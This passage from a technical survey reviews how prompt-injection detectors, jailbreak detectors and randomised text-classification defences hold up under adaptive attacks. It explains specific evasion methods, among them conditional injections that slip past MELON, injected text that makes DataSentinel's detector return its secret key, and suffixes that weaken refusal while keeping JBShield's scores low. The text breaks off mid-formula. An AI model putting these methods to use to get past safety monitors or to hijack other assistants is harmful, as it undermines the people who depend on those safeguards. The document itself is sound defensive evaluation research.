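They ran the search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries to the defended system per scenario. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The static attack is a fixed template from the benchmark, and the second column gives the share of user tasks that the assistant completed without an attack.

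| Detector | Tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard was clearly the most resistant, and on the other three assistants it held the attack's success rate to between 49% and 64%. But it also nearly halved the number of tasks that the Gemini assistant completed. A detector that rejects so much can look robust for that reason alone, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

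The assistant itself provided part of the protection. With GPT-5 Mini, the attack succeeded 75% of the time without a detector, 75% with PromptGuard and 81% with Protect AI. The increase is probably noise, and the Protect AI figure also excludes some scenarios in which the detector had removed the information the attacker was trying to steal.

The rates for the study's 12 defences do not give a fair ranking, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark and chose the attack they expected to work best. The attacker's budget was also large, although the median successful search against these four detectors took at most 93 queries with every assistant. The attacker's access is a more important limitation. Someone who plants text in a web page will not usually see the detector's confidence or the assistant's actions, although an attacker with the same product could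 practise on it.

Nasr and colleagues still consider such detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their results only partly support this, since PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly reduced the success of even the static template. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the fine-tuned classifier cut the success rate of the strongest static attack on GPT-4o from 51% to 8%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 80% to 38%.

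### Why natural-sounding text gets through

Most of the successful inputs did not look like attacks. Many presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the assistant had to complete before it could help the user. Genuine documents contain such steps too. For example, an email may ask the reader to send a form to the accounts department before a payment can go out. Whether such a request is an attack depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and a classifier that sees only the text does not have this information.

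A simple inequality shows why a stricter threshold does not solve the problem. Let P be the distribution of genuine texts and Q the distribution of attack texts. For any detector that looks only at the text,

share of attacks flagged − share of genuine texts flagged ≤ TV(P, Q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of texts. GCG's gibberish almost never occurs in genuine text, so the distance is close to 1 and even a crude filter can catch nearly all of it. If an attacker wrote so naturally that the distance was 0.2, a detector that flagged 1% of genuine texts could catch at most 21% of the attacks. To catch 90%, it would have to flag at least 70% of genuine texts.

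The attacker cannot reduce the distance freely, because the text still has to make the assistant act, and nobody has measured the distance for real attacks. But the search rewards this imitation, because the model proposing attacks receives the detector's confidence for every attempt. Training the classifier on more known attacks changes what it recognises but does not give it the missing context.

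### What people achieved by hand

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks, covering ten models and five defences. Participants submitted text for the assistant to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. The organisers did not tell them that a defence might be present. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked.

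People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the participants, since several hundred people might attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

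The success rate per submission is a poor measure of a detector. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded, compared with 9.3% in the same task without it. It is much more likely that the two challenges attracted different people, or that participants resubmitted variations of attacks that worked, than that PromptGuard made the assistant easier to fool.

### DataSentinel and the secret key

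Other detectors rely on something that the attacker supposedly does not know. In known-answer detection, the defender gives a separate detection model g an instruction s(k) to repeat a random key k and ignore the text that follows, and then appends the incoming text x. The detector flags x if the key is missing from the reply:

k ∉ g(s(k) ‖ x),

where ‖ joins two pieces of text. If x contains an injected instruction, g should follow it and forget the key. The detection model therefore has to be gullible, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs, the seven-billion-parameter Mistral-7B, to be more so. They simulated a contest between attacker and defender, which in simplified form is

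min_g { max_z [−ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x_z)) − α · ℓ(y, f(t ‖ x_z))] + β · ℓ(k, g(s(k) ‖ x)) }.

Here f is the main model, t is its proper instruction, and y is the output the attacker wants from it. The text x_z carries an injection introduced by the tokens z, and ℓ(a, b) is small when model b is likely to output a. The attacker chooses z so that g still returns the key while f outputs y. The defender then updates g so that it returns the key on clean text but not on injected text. Three rounds of these two steps took about three hours on one graphics card.

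DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections from nine published attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks. Two were written by hand, and the third ran GCG against the detector with a new random key at each of 50 steps, which in effect averages over the defender's random choice, as EOT does. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these, except when the attacker's task and the intended task were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. In that case the attacker can use an ordinary adversarial example, changing the text until the classifier gives the wrong label, without injecting an instruction.

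Three months later, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, found a more basic flaw. The attacker does not know the key, but the key sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text, where the detection model can read it. An injected instruction can therefore make the model return the key. The probability of missing an attack is

ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the probability that g obeys the defender despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it obeys an injected instruction which produces the key. Training g to be gullible reduces ε₁ but increases ε₂.

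The attack is a hand-written text containing a condition that makes the detection model return the key and the main model carry out the attacker's task. It needs no access to model weights and no optimisation. In a test with 500 random keys, it extracted the key 94% of the time on average. DataSentinel detected between 1.3% and 12.7% of the attacks for six of the seven injected tasks, and 53.5% for summarisation, the task used in its fine-tuning. The injected task succeeded up to 88% of the time, close to the rate without a detector. Compared with the same model before fine-tuning, DataSentinel was about one percentage point better on existing attacks and up to 88 points worse on this one.

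One of the hand-written attacks Liu and colleagues tried also contained a condition of this kind, and their detector caught it. The later version used different wording and dropped the genuine text around the injection. A defender who tests an attack idea in only one wording learns little about whether it works.

Nasr and colleagues also broke DataSentinel, using a different method based on reinforcement learning. A model with no safety training proposed the attacks and had five attempts per session. Its score combined progress on the attacker's task with how likely the detection model was to output the key. The attack made the target model do spam classification instead of sentiment analysis, and vice versa, with over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as without a defence. The injected text redefined the task, so it looked like guidance on how to do the job. The score stayed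 low for much of the training, then rose sharply within a few rounds, so an evaluator who ran fewer rounds could have stopped before the rise and wrongly reported that the defence was robust.

### MELON's second run

MELON, from Zhu and colleagues, protects assistants that use tools. It relies on the idea that a hijacked assistant's actions no longer depend on the user's request. At each step, the defender runs the assistant normally and again with the request replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the documents retrieved so far. If both runs make a similar tool call, for example an email to the same address, the instruction must have come from the documents, and MELON stops the assistant. It compares each call in the normal run with all earlier calls in the second run, because a hijacked assistant may finish part of the user's task before following the injected instruction.

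With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average success rate of four static attacks from 16% to 0.24%. It roughly doubles the number of model calls and raised an alarm on 9% of ordinary tasks. In all of those tasks, the user had asked the assistant to carry out instructions found in an outside source, which Zhu and colleagues regard as a real risk. Among 66 attacks that got through, 73% achieved their goal in the assistant's written reply, which MELON does not check.

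The paper also offers a guarantee for a version that averages over n different neutral requests. If μ is the average similarity between the two runs under attack and θ is the alarm threshold, then by Hoeffding's inequality

probability of a miss ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²), provided that μ > θ.

However, the attacker can push μ below θ with a text that triggers the malicious action only when the user's real request is present, because the other run then produces no matching call. The same inequality then gives an upper bound on the probability of detection, and adding more neutral requests makes a miss more likely.

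Nasr and colleagues found texts that worked only in MELON's normal run. On Llama-3.3-70B, their search succeeded 76% of the time even when the proposing model had no description of MELON, because it happened to find such wordings. When the proposing model was given a description, the search quickly found the conditional strategy and succeeded 95% of the time. With the description, the success rate was 89% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% on GPT-5 Mini.

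MELON did better against the human attackers in the competition, who did not know about it. It lowered the success rate per submission for five of the six models, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%, but 69 submissions still succeeded. Its protection seems to depend largely on attackers not thinking of a conditional instruction, and anyone who has read about the defence will think of one.

### JBShield and its replacement

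Jailbreak detectors can also read the protected model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes for each token at each of its layers. JBShield compares the activation at the last token with two directions learned from examples. The toxic direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the jailbreak direction separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful requests. JBShield flags a prompt only if both scores, s_t and s_j, reach their thresholds:

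s_t ≥ T_t and s_j ≥ T_j.

JBShield's creators reported a 0% success rate for an adaptive version of GCG on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) note that JBShield's creators published neither the attack's code nor the details of its objective. Derya and Sunar built their own attack, which optimises a suffix to weaken the model's internal refusal signal while keeping the toxic score below its threshold. The attack leaves the jailbreak score high, because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores exceed their thresholds.

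Derya and Sunar tested the combined attack on 100 harmful requests, with full access to the model and the detector. Weakening refusal alone succeeded at most 6% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly every suffix. The combined attack reached 53.4% in its best setting and averaged 46.2% over five settings. These figures count only requests for which the search produced a suffix, so 53.4% corresponds to about 47 of the 100 requests. When they recalibrated JBShield on different numbers of examples, the success rate varied between 43.6% and 64.1%. A second component of JBShield, which adjusts the activations to restore refusal, reduced the best result from 53.4% to 30.7%.

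Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. This gives a fingerprint f of 15 numbers. RTV computes the fingerprint's distance from typical harmless prompts and from typical harmful ones,

d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)),

with the mean μ and covariance Σ of each group, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. Plain harmful requests therefore pass, and the model's own training has to refuse them. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that the attack on JBShield had produced.

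An attack designed to evade RTV succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps. Derya and Sunar attribute this to a conflict at one of the layers, where weakening refusal and imitating the fingerprint of a harmless prompt require opposite activations. But the attack may have been weak. Its loss included the term 0.1/(d₊² + ε), where d₊ is the distance from the harmless group and ε is tiny. At a distance of 7, typical of the earlier attack's prompts, the term is about 0.002, while the cosine that measures refusal ranges from −1 to 1. The loss therefore gave almost no reward for avoiding the detector until a prompt was already close to the harmless group. As printed, minimising the term would also increase the distance, although that may be a misprint.

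RTV is also weaker than JBShield against several older attacks. It caught 58% of the fluent prompts from PAIR, where JBShield caught 77%, and 72% of those from AutoDAN, where JBShield caught 97%. JBShield was calibrated on examples of each attack, which helped it and which RTV does not need. All the experiments used Llama-3-8B, and only RTV's creators have attacked it.

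## Randomly masking or replacing words before classification

Randomised defences classify many randomly changed copies of a text instead of trying to detect altered text. How robust such a defence looks depends heavily on how the defender combines the results, because that also determines what a score-based attacker can see.

### SAFER and RanMASK

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word in every copy of the text with a random pick from that word's list of permitted synonyms, which includes the word itself. "The film was funny" may become "The movie was amusing" in one copy and "The film was comical" in the next.

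RanMASK, which Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) present in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, instead hides a fixed share of the words, up to 90%. It needs no synonym lists, so the defender does not have to guess which synonyms an attacker will use. It also works against misspellings, because a hidden word has no effect, however the attacker changed it. It loses some accuracy on unaltered text. *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related defence, reports RanMASK's accuracy on AG's News as 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden and 91.1% with 90% hidden.

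Both defences work in three steps:

1. Train. The defender fine-tunes the classifier on corrupted training texts with their original labels.
2. Draw copies. For each incoming text, the defender makes n copies with fresh random changes and classifies all of them.
3. Combine. The defender averages the classifier's scores over the copies or takes a majority vote.

Training on masked texts matters because a classifier trained only on complete texts performs badly when nine words in ten are missing. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied RanMASK to a BERT classifier without this training and with a single copy per text. Its accuracy on AG's News was 0% under all three attacks tested. With the training and many copies, its accuracy under TextFooler was 54.6%. Classifying many copies takes a lot of computation, and on IMDB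 both defences took more than 23 times as long as the bare classifier.

Zeng and colleagues, and Ye, Gong and Liu, also prove that for certain texts no permitted change can alter the classifier's answer, but the results below concern how well the defences withstand actual attacks.

### One sentence in five masked copies

For example, the undefended classifier labels the altered review "The film was laughable and I would watch it again" negative. The defender makes five copies of the review and hides eight of the ten words in each. The margin in the table is the classifier's raw score for "positive" minus its raw score for "negative". The numbers are invented.

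| Copy | Visible words | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | watch, again | +1.4 | positive |
| 2 | film, would | +0.2 | positive |
| 3 | laughable, it | −2.2 | negative |
| 4 | the, again | +0.6 | positive |
| 5 | I, watch | +0.4 | positive |

The vote is four to one for "positive". The average margin is +0.08, so averaging also gives "positive", but only just.

In general, let x_1, …, x_n be the copies and z_c the classifier's raw score for label c. The two ways of combining are

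average: S_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_j z_c(x_j), and
vote: V_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_j 1[label of x_j is c].

The defended classifier returns the label with the highest S or V. A score-based attacker receives the same values, usually with S converted into probabilities.

The advantage of voting is that no copy can count for more than one vote. Raw scores have no fixed limit, so a word with an extreme effect can swing their average even if few copies contain it. If the classifier had been surer about the third copy, with a margin of −3.9, the average would have fallen to −0.26 and the label would have been wrong, but the vote would still have been four to one.

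### How a vote hides the attacker's progress

Voting also makes a defence look better than it is. If no synonym for a word reduces the classifier's confidence, TextFooler leaves the word unchanged and moves to the next one.

The average AG's News item has 44 words, so a defender who hides 5% of them hides about two per copy. The 100 copies are then nearly identical, and the classifier treats them nearly alike. The table shows an attacker who happens to make four good swaps in a row. Its numbers are again invented, and they assume that the classifier's confidence in the correct label varies across the copies by about 0.05 around its average.

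| Swaps made | Average confidence in the correct label | Share of votes for the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.16 |

An attacker who sees the average can tell that each swap helped, but one who sees the vote gets 1.00 for the original text and after each of the first three swaps, and so cannot distinguish a good first swap from a useless one. With 50 synonyms for each of 44 words, nearly all of the 2,200 possible first swaps would score 1.00. TextFooler stops, and the evaluator counts the text as robust although four swaps would have changed its label.

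The problem is smaller when the copies differ a lot. With 90% of the words hidden, each copy shows only about four words, and the vote for the correct label might be 0.83. A good swap could lower it to 0.78, and the attacker can use that drop to guide its search.

### The 2021 ablation

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the two ways of combining copies on the same defences in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They fine-tuned BERT on AG's News, used 100 copies per text, and attacked 1,000 test texts. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words, choose from up to 50 synonyms for each, and send at most 50 queries per word of the text. The attacker and the defender drew their synonyms from different sets of word vectors. The last two columns give accuracy under TextFooler.

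| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Scores averaged | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

(The undefended classifier has no copies to combine, so its figure is the same in both columns.)

When the attacker saw averaged scores, RanMASK with 5% of the words masked was barely better than no defence. Voting raised its accuracy under attack by 47 points without changing its accuracy on unaltered texts. SAFER gained as much from voting. With 90% of the words masked, RanMASK gained only 10 points, as one would expect if voting mainly hid small changes in confidence.

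Voting reversed the ranking of the two versions of RanMASK. A developer who tuned the masking rate on voted results would have chosen 5%, which gives almost no protection when the attacker sees averaged scores.

Li and colleagues explained the gain in much the same way. When the copies differ little, the votes are nearly unanimous, and the attacker has to work from labels alone. They thought comparing voted defences with others might be unfair, since no effective attack on votes had been published, and recommended averaged scores for future tests. Their own adversarial training method kept 51.5% in the same TextFooler test, more than any of the randomised defences with averaged scores.

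Even with averaging, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when the defender did not know the attacker's synonyms. It was 46.6% when both used the same lists, but a real defender cannot count on that. The ranking also varied with the dataset. On the much longer IMDB reviews, with 16 copies and averaged scores, SAFER kept 39.5% accuracy and RanMASK 22.0%, compared with 10.3% for the undefended classifier.

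### RSMI: noise inside the model and targeted masking

Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add random noise to the outputs of three or four of the classifier's hidden layers. They also hide words, but choose the most influential ones instead of leaving the choice entirely to chance. They call the defence RSMI and train the classifier with both the noise and the masking. At test time, it works as follows:

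1. Run the classifier, then compute how strongly its loss depends on each token's vector. The tokens with the largest gradients are the most influential.
2. Hide the top two to four tokens, depending on the model and dataset, and classify this text five times with fresh noise. If the five results agree strongly enough, return their label. At the published settings, this seems to require all five to agree.
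3. Otherwise, make 50 copies, hide a random selection of influential tokens in each, and take a majority vote.

In the film review, the two most influential words might be "laughable" and "again". Masking them would leave "The film was … and I would watch it …", without the attacker's word. RanMASK would also hide "laughable" in most copies, but only by hiding nearly all the other words.

For their main tests, Moon and colleagues replaced the vote in step 3 with averaged scores, because a vote conceals the changes in confidence that the attacks rely on and could give a false impression of robustness. They then repeated the tests with the vote. Under TextFooler, the accuracies were:

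| Classifier and dataset | No defence | RSMI, averaged | RSMI, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG's News | 16.8% | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa, AG's News | 23.9% | 74.1% | 86.1% |
| BERT, IMDB | 5.9% | 56.4% | 77.2% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.5% | 73.4% | 81.9% |

Voting added between 8.5 and 22.2 points. Moon and colleagues consider it a practical defence against attackers who need probabilities, which is fair if the attacker has no other way to search. Their averaged figures are much higher than those for SAFER or RanMASK in the 2021 ablation, but the two studies set different limits on the attacker. Moon and colleagues also changed only step 3, so the answer still came from a vote whenever the first five results agreed. Some of the stalling may therefore remain in the averaged figures.

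In another experiment, Moon and colleagues removed the noise and the two-stage procedure, hid a few tokens entirely at random, and varied the number of copies. With two tokens hidden, attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time against one copy, 90.8% against five and 96.3% against fifty. With four hidden, the rate rose from 65.3% to 82.6%. Extra copies should make the classifier steadier, so the rate most likely rose because they made the attacker's feedback steadier too. Moon and colleagues conclude that the robustness of random masking came largely from obfuscating the attack. Nobody ran this check on RS&V, the detector that votes over random synonyms.

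Hiding the most influential tokens without adding noise did not do much better, and attacks still succeeded between 81% and 97% of the time, depending on how many tokens the defender hid. Most of RSMI's advantage therefore appears once the noise and repeated sampling are added. The noise may well make the classifier smoother and more robust, but it is more doubtful that the two-stage sampling does. The sampling raised accuracy under TextFooler from 64% to 74.1% in one setting, but Moon and colleagues credit this to the attacker finding it harder to estimate which way to change the text.

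They also classified each text from the successful attacks in 1,000 further independent runs, and in a typical run most of the texts got the correct label again. Many of the attacks had apparently stopped when an unlucky random draw gave the wrong label. This partly favours RSMI, since a text that fools the classifier once in five submissions is a poor adversarial example. But an attacker who can resubmit the same text needs only one failure, as the tests of diffusion purifiers showed. An attacker could also keep editing until the text fooled the classifier on most draws, and the reruns did not test how often that would work.

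### AdvFooler: randomness meant to mislead the search

Hoang and colleagues, by contrast, set out to make searches stall. Their defence, AdvFooler, adds a little random noise to the classifier's hidden layers every time it runs. It needs no retraining and no copies, and it increased the running time on IMDB by only 2.6%. The defender chooses the noise level so that accuracy on unaltered texts falls by at most one percentage point.

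Random masking or replacement disrupts the step in which an attacker ranks words by how far the score for the correct label drops without them. Noise in the model makes each measurement of this drop random, though centred on the true value. In one news item, the most important token was "Airlines" for the classifier without noise but "Yesterday" for the noisy one. An attacker who relies on the second ranking will waste effort on "Yesterday".

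As with the random image defences, the noise slows the attacker's search but does not hide the original scores, because it averages out over many measurements. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could roughly recover the scores this way, but they leave this attacker out of their main evaluation. An appendix tests versions of TextBugger and TextFooler that average over random draws, using the expectation-over-transformation idea from image attacks. The accuracies below are for BERT.

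| Defence and attack | AG's News, TextBugger | AG's News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, ordinary attack | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaged attack, same query limit | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, averaged attack, ten times the limit | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

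(The appendix gives 40.7% for the ordinary TextFooler attack on IMDB. The main results give 49.1%, and list 40.7% for a different attack, BERT-Attack.)

With the original query limit, averaging over random draws made the attack worse because it used up the queries before finding a text that fooled the classifier. With ten times as many queries, averaging removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG's News, but most of the gain on IMDB remained. Hoang and colleagues conclude from this experiment that draw-averaged attacks have limited practical value against AdvFooler. That is reasonable for a service that can enforce a strict query limit. As a claim about robustness, it is hard to reconcile with the AG's News results, where the higher query limit brought the defended classifier within about five points of the undefended one.

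The IMDB result is harder to interpret. The noise may correct many altered reviews, or the attacker may have averaged too few draws or still run out of queries. The appendix does not give the number of draws per query, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

A clearer warning comes from a second test, which used HotFlip, a white-box attack that chooses replacements using gradients. On AG's News, AdvFooler kept 60.8% accuracy on texts that HotFlip produced against the noisy model, but only 48.3% on texts produced against the bare classifier and then replayed. On IMDB, the figures were 84.4% and 77.3%. HotFlip did worse with access to the defence than without it, so the noise must have been obstructing its search. The replayed texts still worked less well on AdvFooler than on the bare classifier, which kept 37.7% on AG's News and 59.3% on IMDB, so the noise also undoes some attacks,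 probably those that had only just changed the label.

### Which part of the gain is real

RanMASK with 90% of the words hidden is the strongest case for real robustness. A word the attacker swaps in is visible in only about one copy in ten, so the attacker needs many swaps to affect most of the copies, and averaging cannot change that. Even with averaged scores, the defence kept 19 points more accuracy than the bare classifier. It also lost nearly three points of accuracy on unaltered texts. Work on image preprocessing would lead us to expect this kind of trade-off from a defence whose randomness has a real effect.

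Even this figure may be too high, because the search was still noisy. Suppose that confidence in the correct label varies between copies with a standard deviation of 0.35. The average over 100 copies has a standard error of 0.035. A good swap that lowers confidence by 0.4 in the tenth of copies where it is visible lowers the average by only 0.04. If the attacker compares it once with a useless swap, the useless one looks better about 21% of the time, and there may be dozens of useless ones. Averaging 20 of these 100-copy scores for each candidate would make such mistakes very rare, but it would take 2,000 classifier runs per candidate.

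At the other extreme, RanMASK with 5% of words hidden produces nearly identical copies of a text, so the averaged and voted versions should give the same label for nearly every text, and a text that fools one should usually fool the other. An attacker with a copy of the model could therefore search against averaged scores and submit the result to the voted version. The voted version's accuracy would probably fall from 68.6% to somewhere near 21.5%, which would mean that nearly all of the gain from voting came from the attacker's search stalling. The same argument applies to most of the 47 points SAFER gained from voting, but less certainly, because random synonyms change many more words. The roughly 13 points that SAFER kept with averaged scores are more likely to be real, at least against an attacker who uses similar synonyms.

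RSMI has the largest average gains over the undefended classifier, at 46 to 73 points, but it is the hardest defence to judge because several of its parts work at least partly by confusing the attacker.

A decision-based attack would directly test the voted versions of SAFER and RanMASK. It uses only the predicted label, so flat scores don't hinder it, and a vote over 100 nearly identical copies almost always returns the same label. If such an attack brought the voted accuracy down towards the averaged figure, that would show the gap between the two came from a stalled search. A failed attack would be weaker evidence, because decision-based searches get less information and are often weaker. For RanMASK with 90% of words hidden and for RSMI, an attack that averages over random draws would be more informative, since their answers vary more from one run to the next.

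None of the studies by Li, Moon and Hoang and their colleagues reports either test on SAFER, RanMASK or RSMI. Hoang and colleagues ran a decision-based attack on AdvFooler. The attack moves a heavily altered text back towards the original and keeps the last version that still got the wrong label. Accuracy under attack was 58.3% for the bare classifier and 78.8% to 85.7% for AdvFooler, whose accuracy rose with the amount of noise. But the attacker queried each version only once, so a chance wrong label could lead the search too far back towards the original, and the text it kept would often get the correct label on a second try. Hoang and colleagues counted a text as adversarial only if most of five reruns gave the wrong label, which is the right way to score the attack. They did not test an attacker who applies the same rule during the search, which would take five times as many queries.

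Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, apply random masking with a vote to the models that rank documents in search engines, where an attacker edits a document to move it up the list. They hide random words in many copies of the text and take a vote across the copies on which of two documents is more relevant. They report that this reduced the success rate of a word- and character-level attack from 57.4% to 16.7%. Since the defence again returns votes, a test with averaged scores would help to show how much of that reduction would remain under a better search.

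## Randomly perturbing prompts to a language model: SmoothLLM

A chat model writes free text, so a defender has no fixed set of labels to vote on. SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead runs the model on several randomly garbled copies of a prompt, takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbreaks, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. It needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights, so a developer can also use it with a commercial model.

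SmoothLLM is based on the observation that GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. When Robey and colleagues replaced 10% of the characters in each suffix with random ones, the success rate fell below 1%.

### How the vote works

For a prompt P, the defence works as follows.

1. Make N copies of P and randomly change q% of the characters in each. The changes can fall anywhere, because the defender does not know whether the prompt has a suffix or where it begins.
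2. Run the model on each copy and collect the N answers.
3. Judge each answer. JB_j is 1 if the answer to copy j is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not.
4. Take the vote: V = 1 if (1/N) Σ_j JB_j > γ, and V = 0 otherwise. The threshold γ is normally 1/2.
5. Pick at random one of the answers that agree with V, and return it.

There are three kinds of change. A swap replaces scattered characters with random ones, an insertion adds random characters between the existing ones, and a patch replaces one continuous stretch of characters with random ones. If three of ten copies produce a harmful answer, the average is 0.3, so V = 0 and the user gets one of the other seven answers. A five-five tie also counts as defended, because the average has to exceed γ.

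For GCG, the judge was again a list of refusal phrases, and any answer without one counted as a jailbreak. An ordinary question therefore produces a vote of 1, and the user gets an ordinary answer. With this judge, the vote in effect shows whether the model mostly refuses.

The same judge decides SmoothLLM's vote and scores the experiment. Rando and colleagues warned that such an overlap makes a defence look good almost automatically. The judge's mistakes can also make the defence look worse than it is. When SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters in a prompt, Llama 2 often replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak.

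### Results against replayed attacks

In the main experiments, Robey and colleagues optimised each GCG suffix against the undefended model and then replayed it on the defended one. With swaps and at least eight copies, the success rate fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. Adding just a second copy greatly reduced the success rate. The table gives success rates with two copies and 10% of the characters changed.

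| Model | No defence | Insertion | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With two copies, the attack must succeed on both to win the vote, so a success rate of 13.9% is hard to reconcile with a rate below 1% for a single altered suffix. Perhaps the defence also garbles the request, which stayed intact in the test of single suffixes, and the judge mistook some of the confused replies for jailbreaks.

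Robey and colleagues also compared defences on JBB-Behaviors, a standard set of harmful requests, running SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy. In the PAIR attack, a language model rewrites the request in fluent language. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
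| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

A perplexity filter stops replayed GCG suffixes just as well as SmoothLLM and does not need ten answers to every prompt. SmoothLLM does better than the filter against PAIR, but nearly half of the PAIR prompts still worked on Vicuna.

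A variant of the defence gives a clue about why. It raises γ to (N − 1)/N, so that a jailbreak needs all ten copies to agree. To preserve quality, it also returns the answer to the original prompt when, according to the paper, the vote finds no jailbreak. Taken literally, this rule would give a GCG attacker the harmful answer, because a fragile suffix fails on the copies but works on the original. The reported success rates for GCG are at most 2%, so the experiment presumably used the opposite condition. If so, PAIR's 43% success rate on Vicuna means that 43% of the prompts jailbroke the model on all ten copies. Requiring ten copies instead of six lowered the success rate by only four percentage points.

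This fits an argument that Gao and colleagues made about random preprocessing of images. For the defence to be usable, a chat model must understand ordinary questions with one character in twenty changed, and a model that can do this can also understand a persuasive paragraph with the same errors. Random character changes mainly disrupt attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens.

SmoothLLM also reduces accuracy on ordinary questions. With ten copies and 5% swaps, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 62.1%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 66.1%. Random guessing gives 50%, so Llama 2 lost more than half of its margin over guessing. On OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, both models fell from about 33% to 23.2%, which is no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the OpenBookQA results as particularly close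 to the undefended ones, which seems generous. Patches reduced accuracy less than swaps did, but they also stopped fewer attacks when the defender used two copies.

### When the vote holds

Let α be the probability that a random copy of a given attack prompt does not lead to a jailbreak. The copies are independent draws, so the number of copies that stop the attack follows a binomial distribution. With γ = 1/2, the defence succeeds if at least half of them do:

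defence success probability = Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^{N−t}.

With N = 10, the sum runs from five copies to ten. The table shows how the result depends on α and the number of copies.

| α | N = 2 | N = 10 | N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62% | 59% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 15% | 5% |

Voting amplifies the more likely outcome on a single copy. If each copy stops the attack nine times in ten, a vote over ten copies almost always stops it. If each copy stops it only three times in ten, the vote succeeds 15% of the time, and adding copies weakens the defence. At α = 0.5, the vote still succeeds more than half the time because a tie counts in the defence's favour.

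The attacker's choice of prompt affects α. The replayed GCG suffixes have a high α because nobody had optimised them to survive random changes. A dangerous attack against SmoothLLM is therefore one that survives these changes, even if it works less reliably on the unaltered prompt than an ordinary GCG suffix.

### The k-unstable assumption

Robey and colleagues also offer a guarantee, which depends on an assumption about the suffix. They call a suffix S k-unstable if, for every altered suffix S′ of the same length,

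the jailbreak fails with S′ ⇔ d_H(S, S′) ≥ k,

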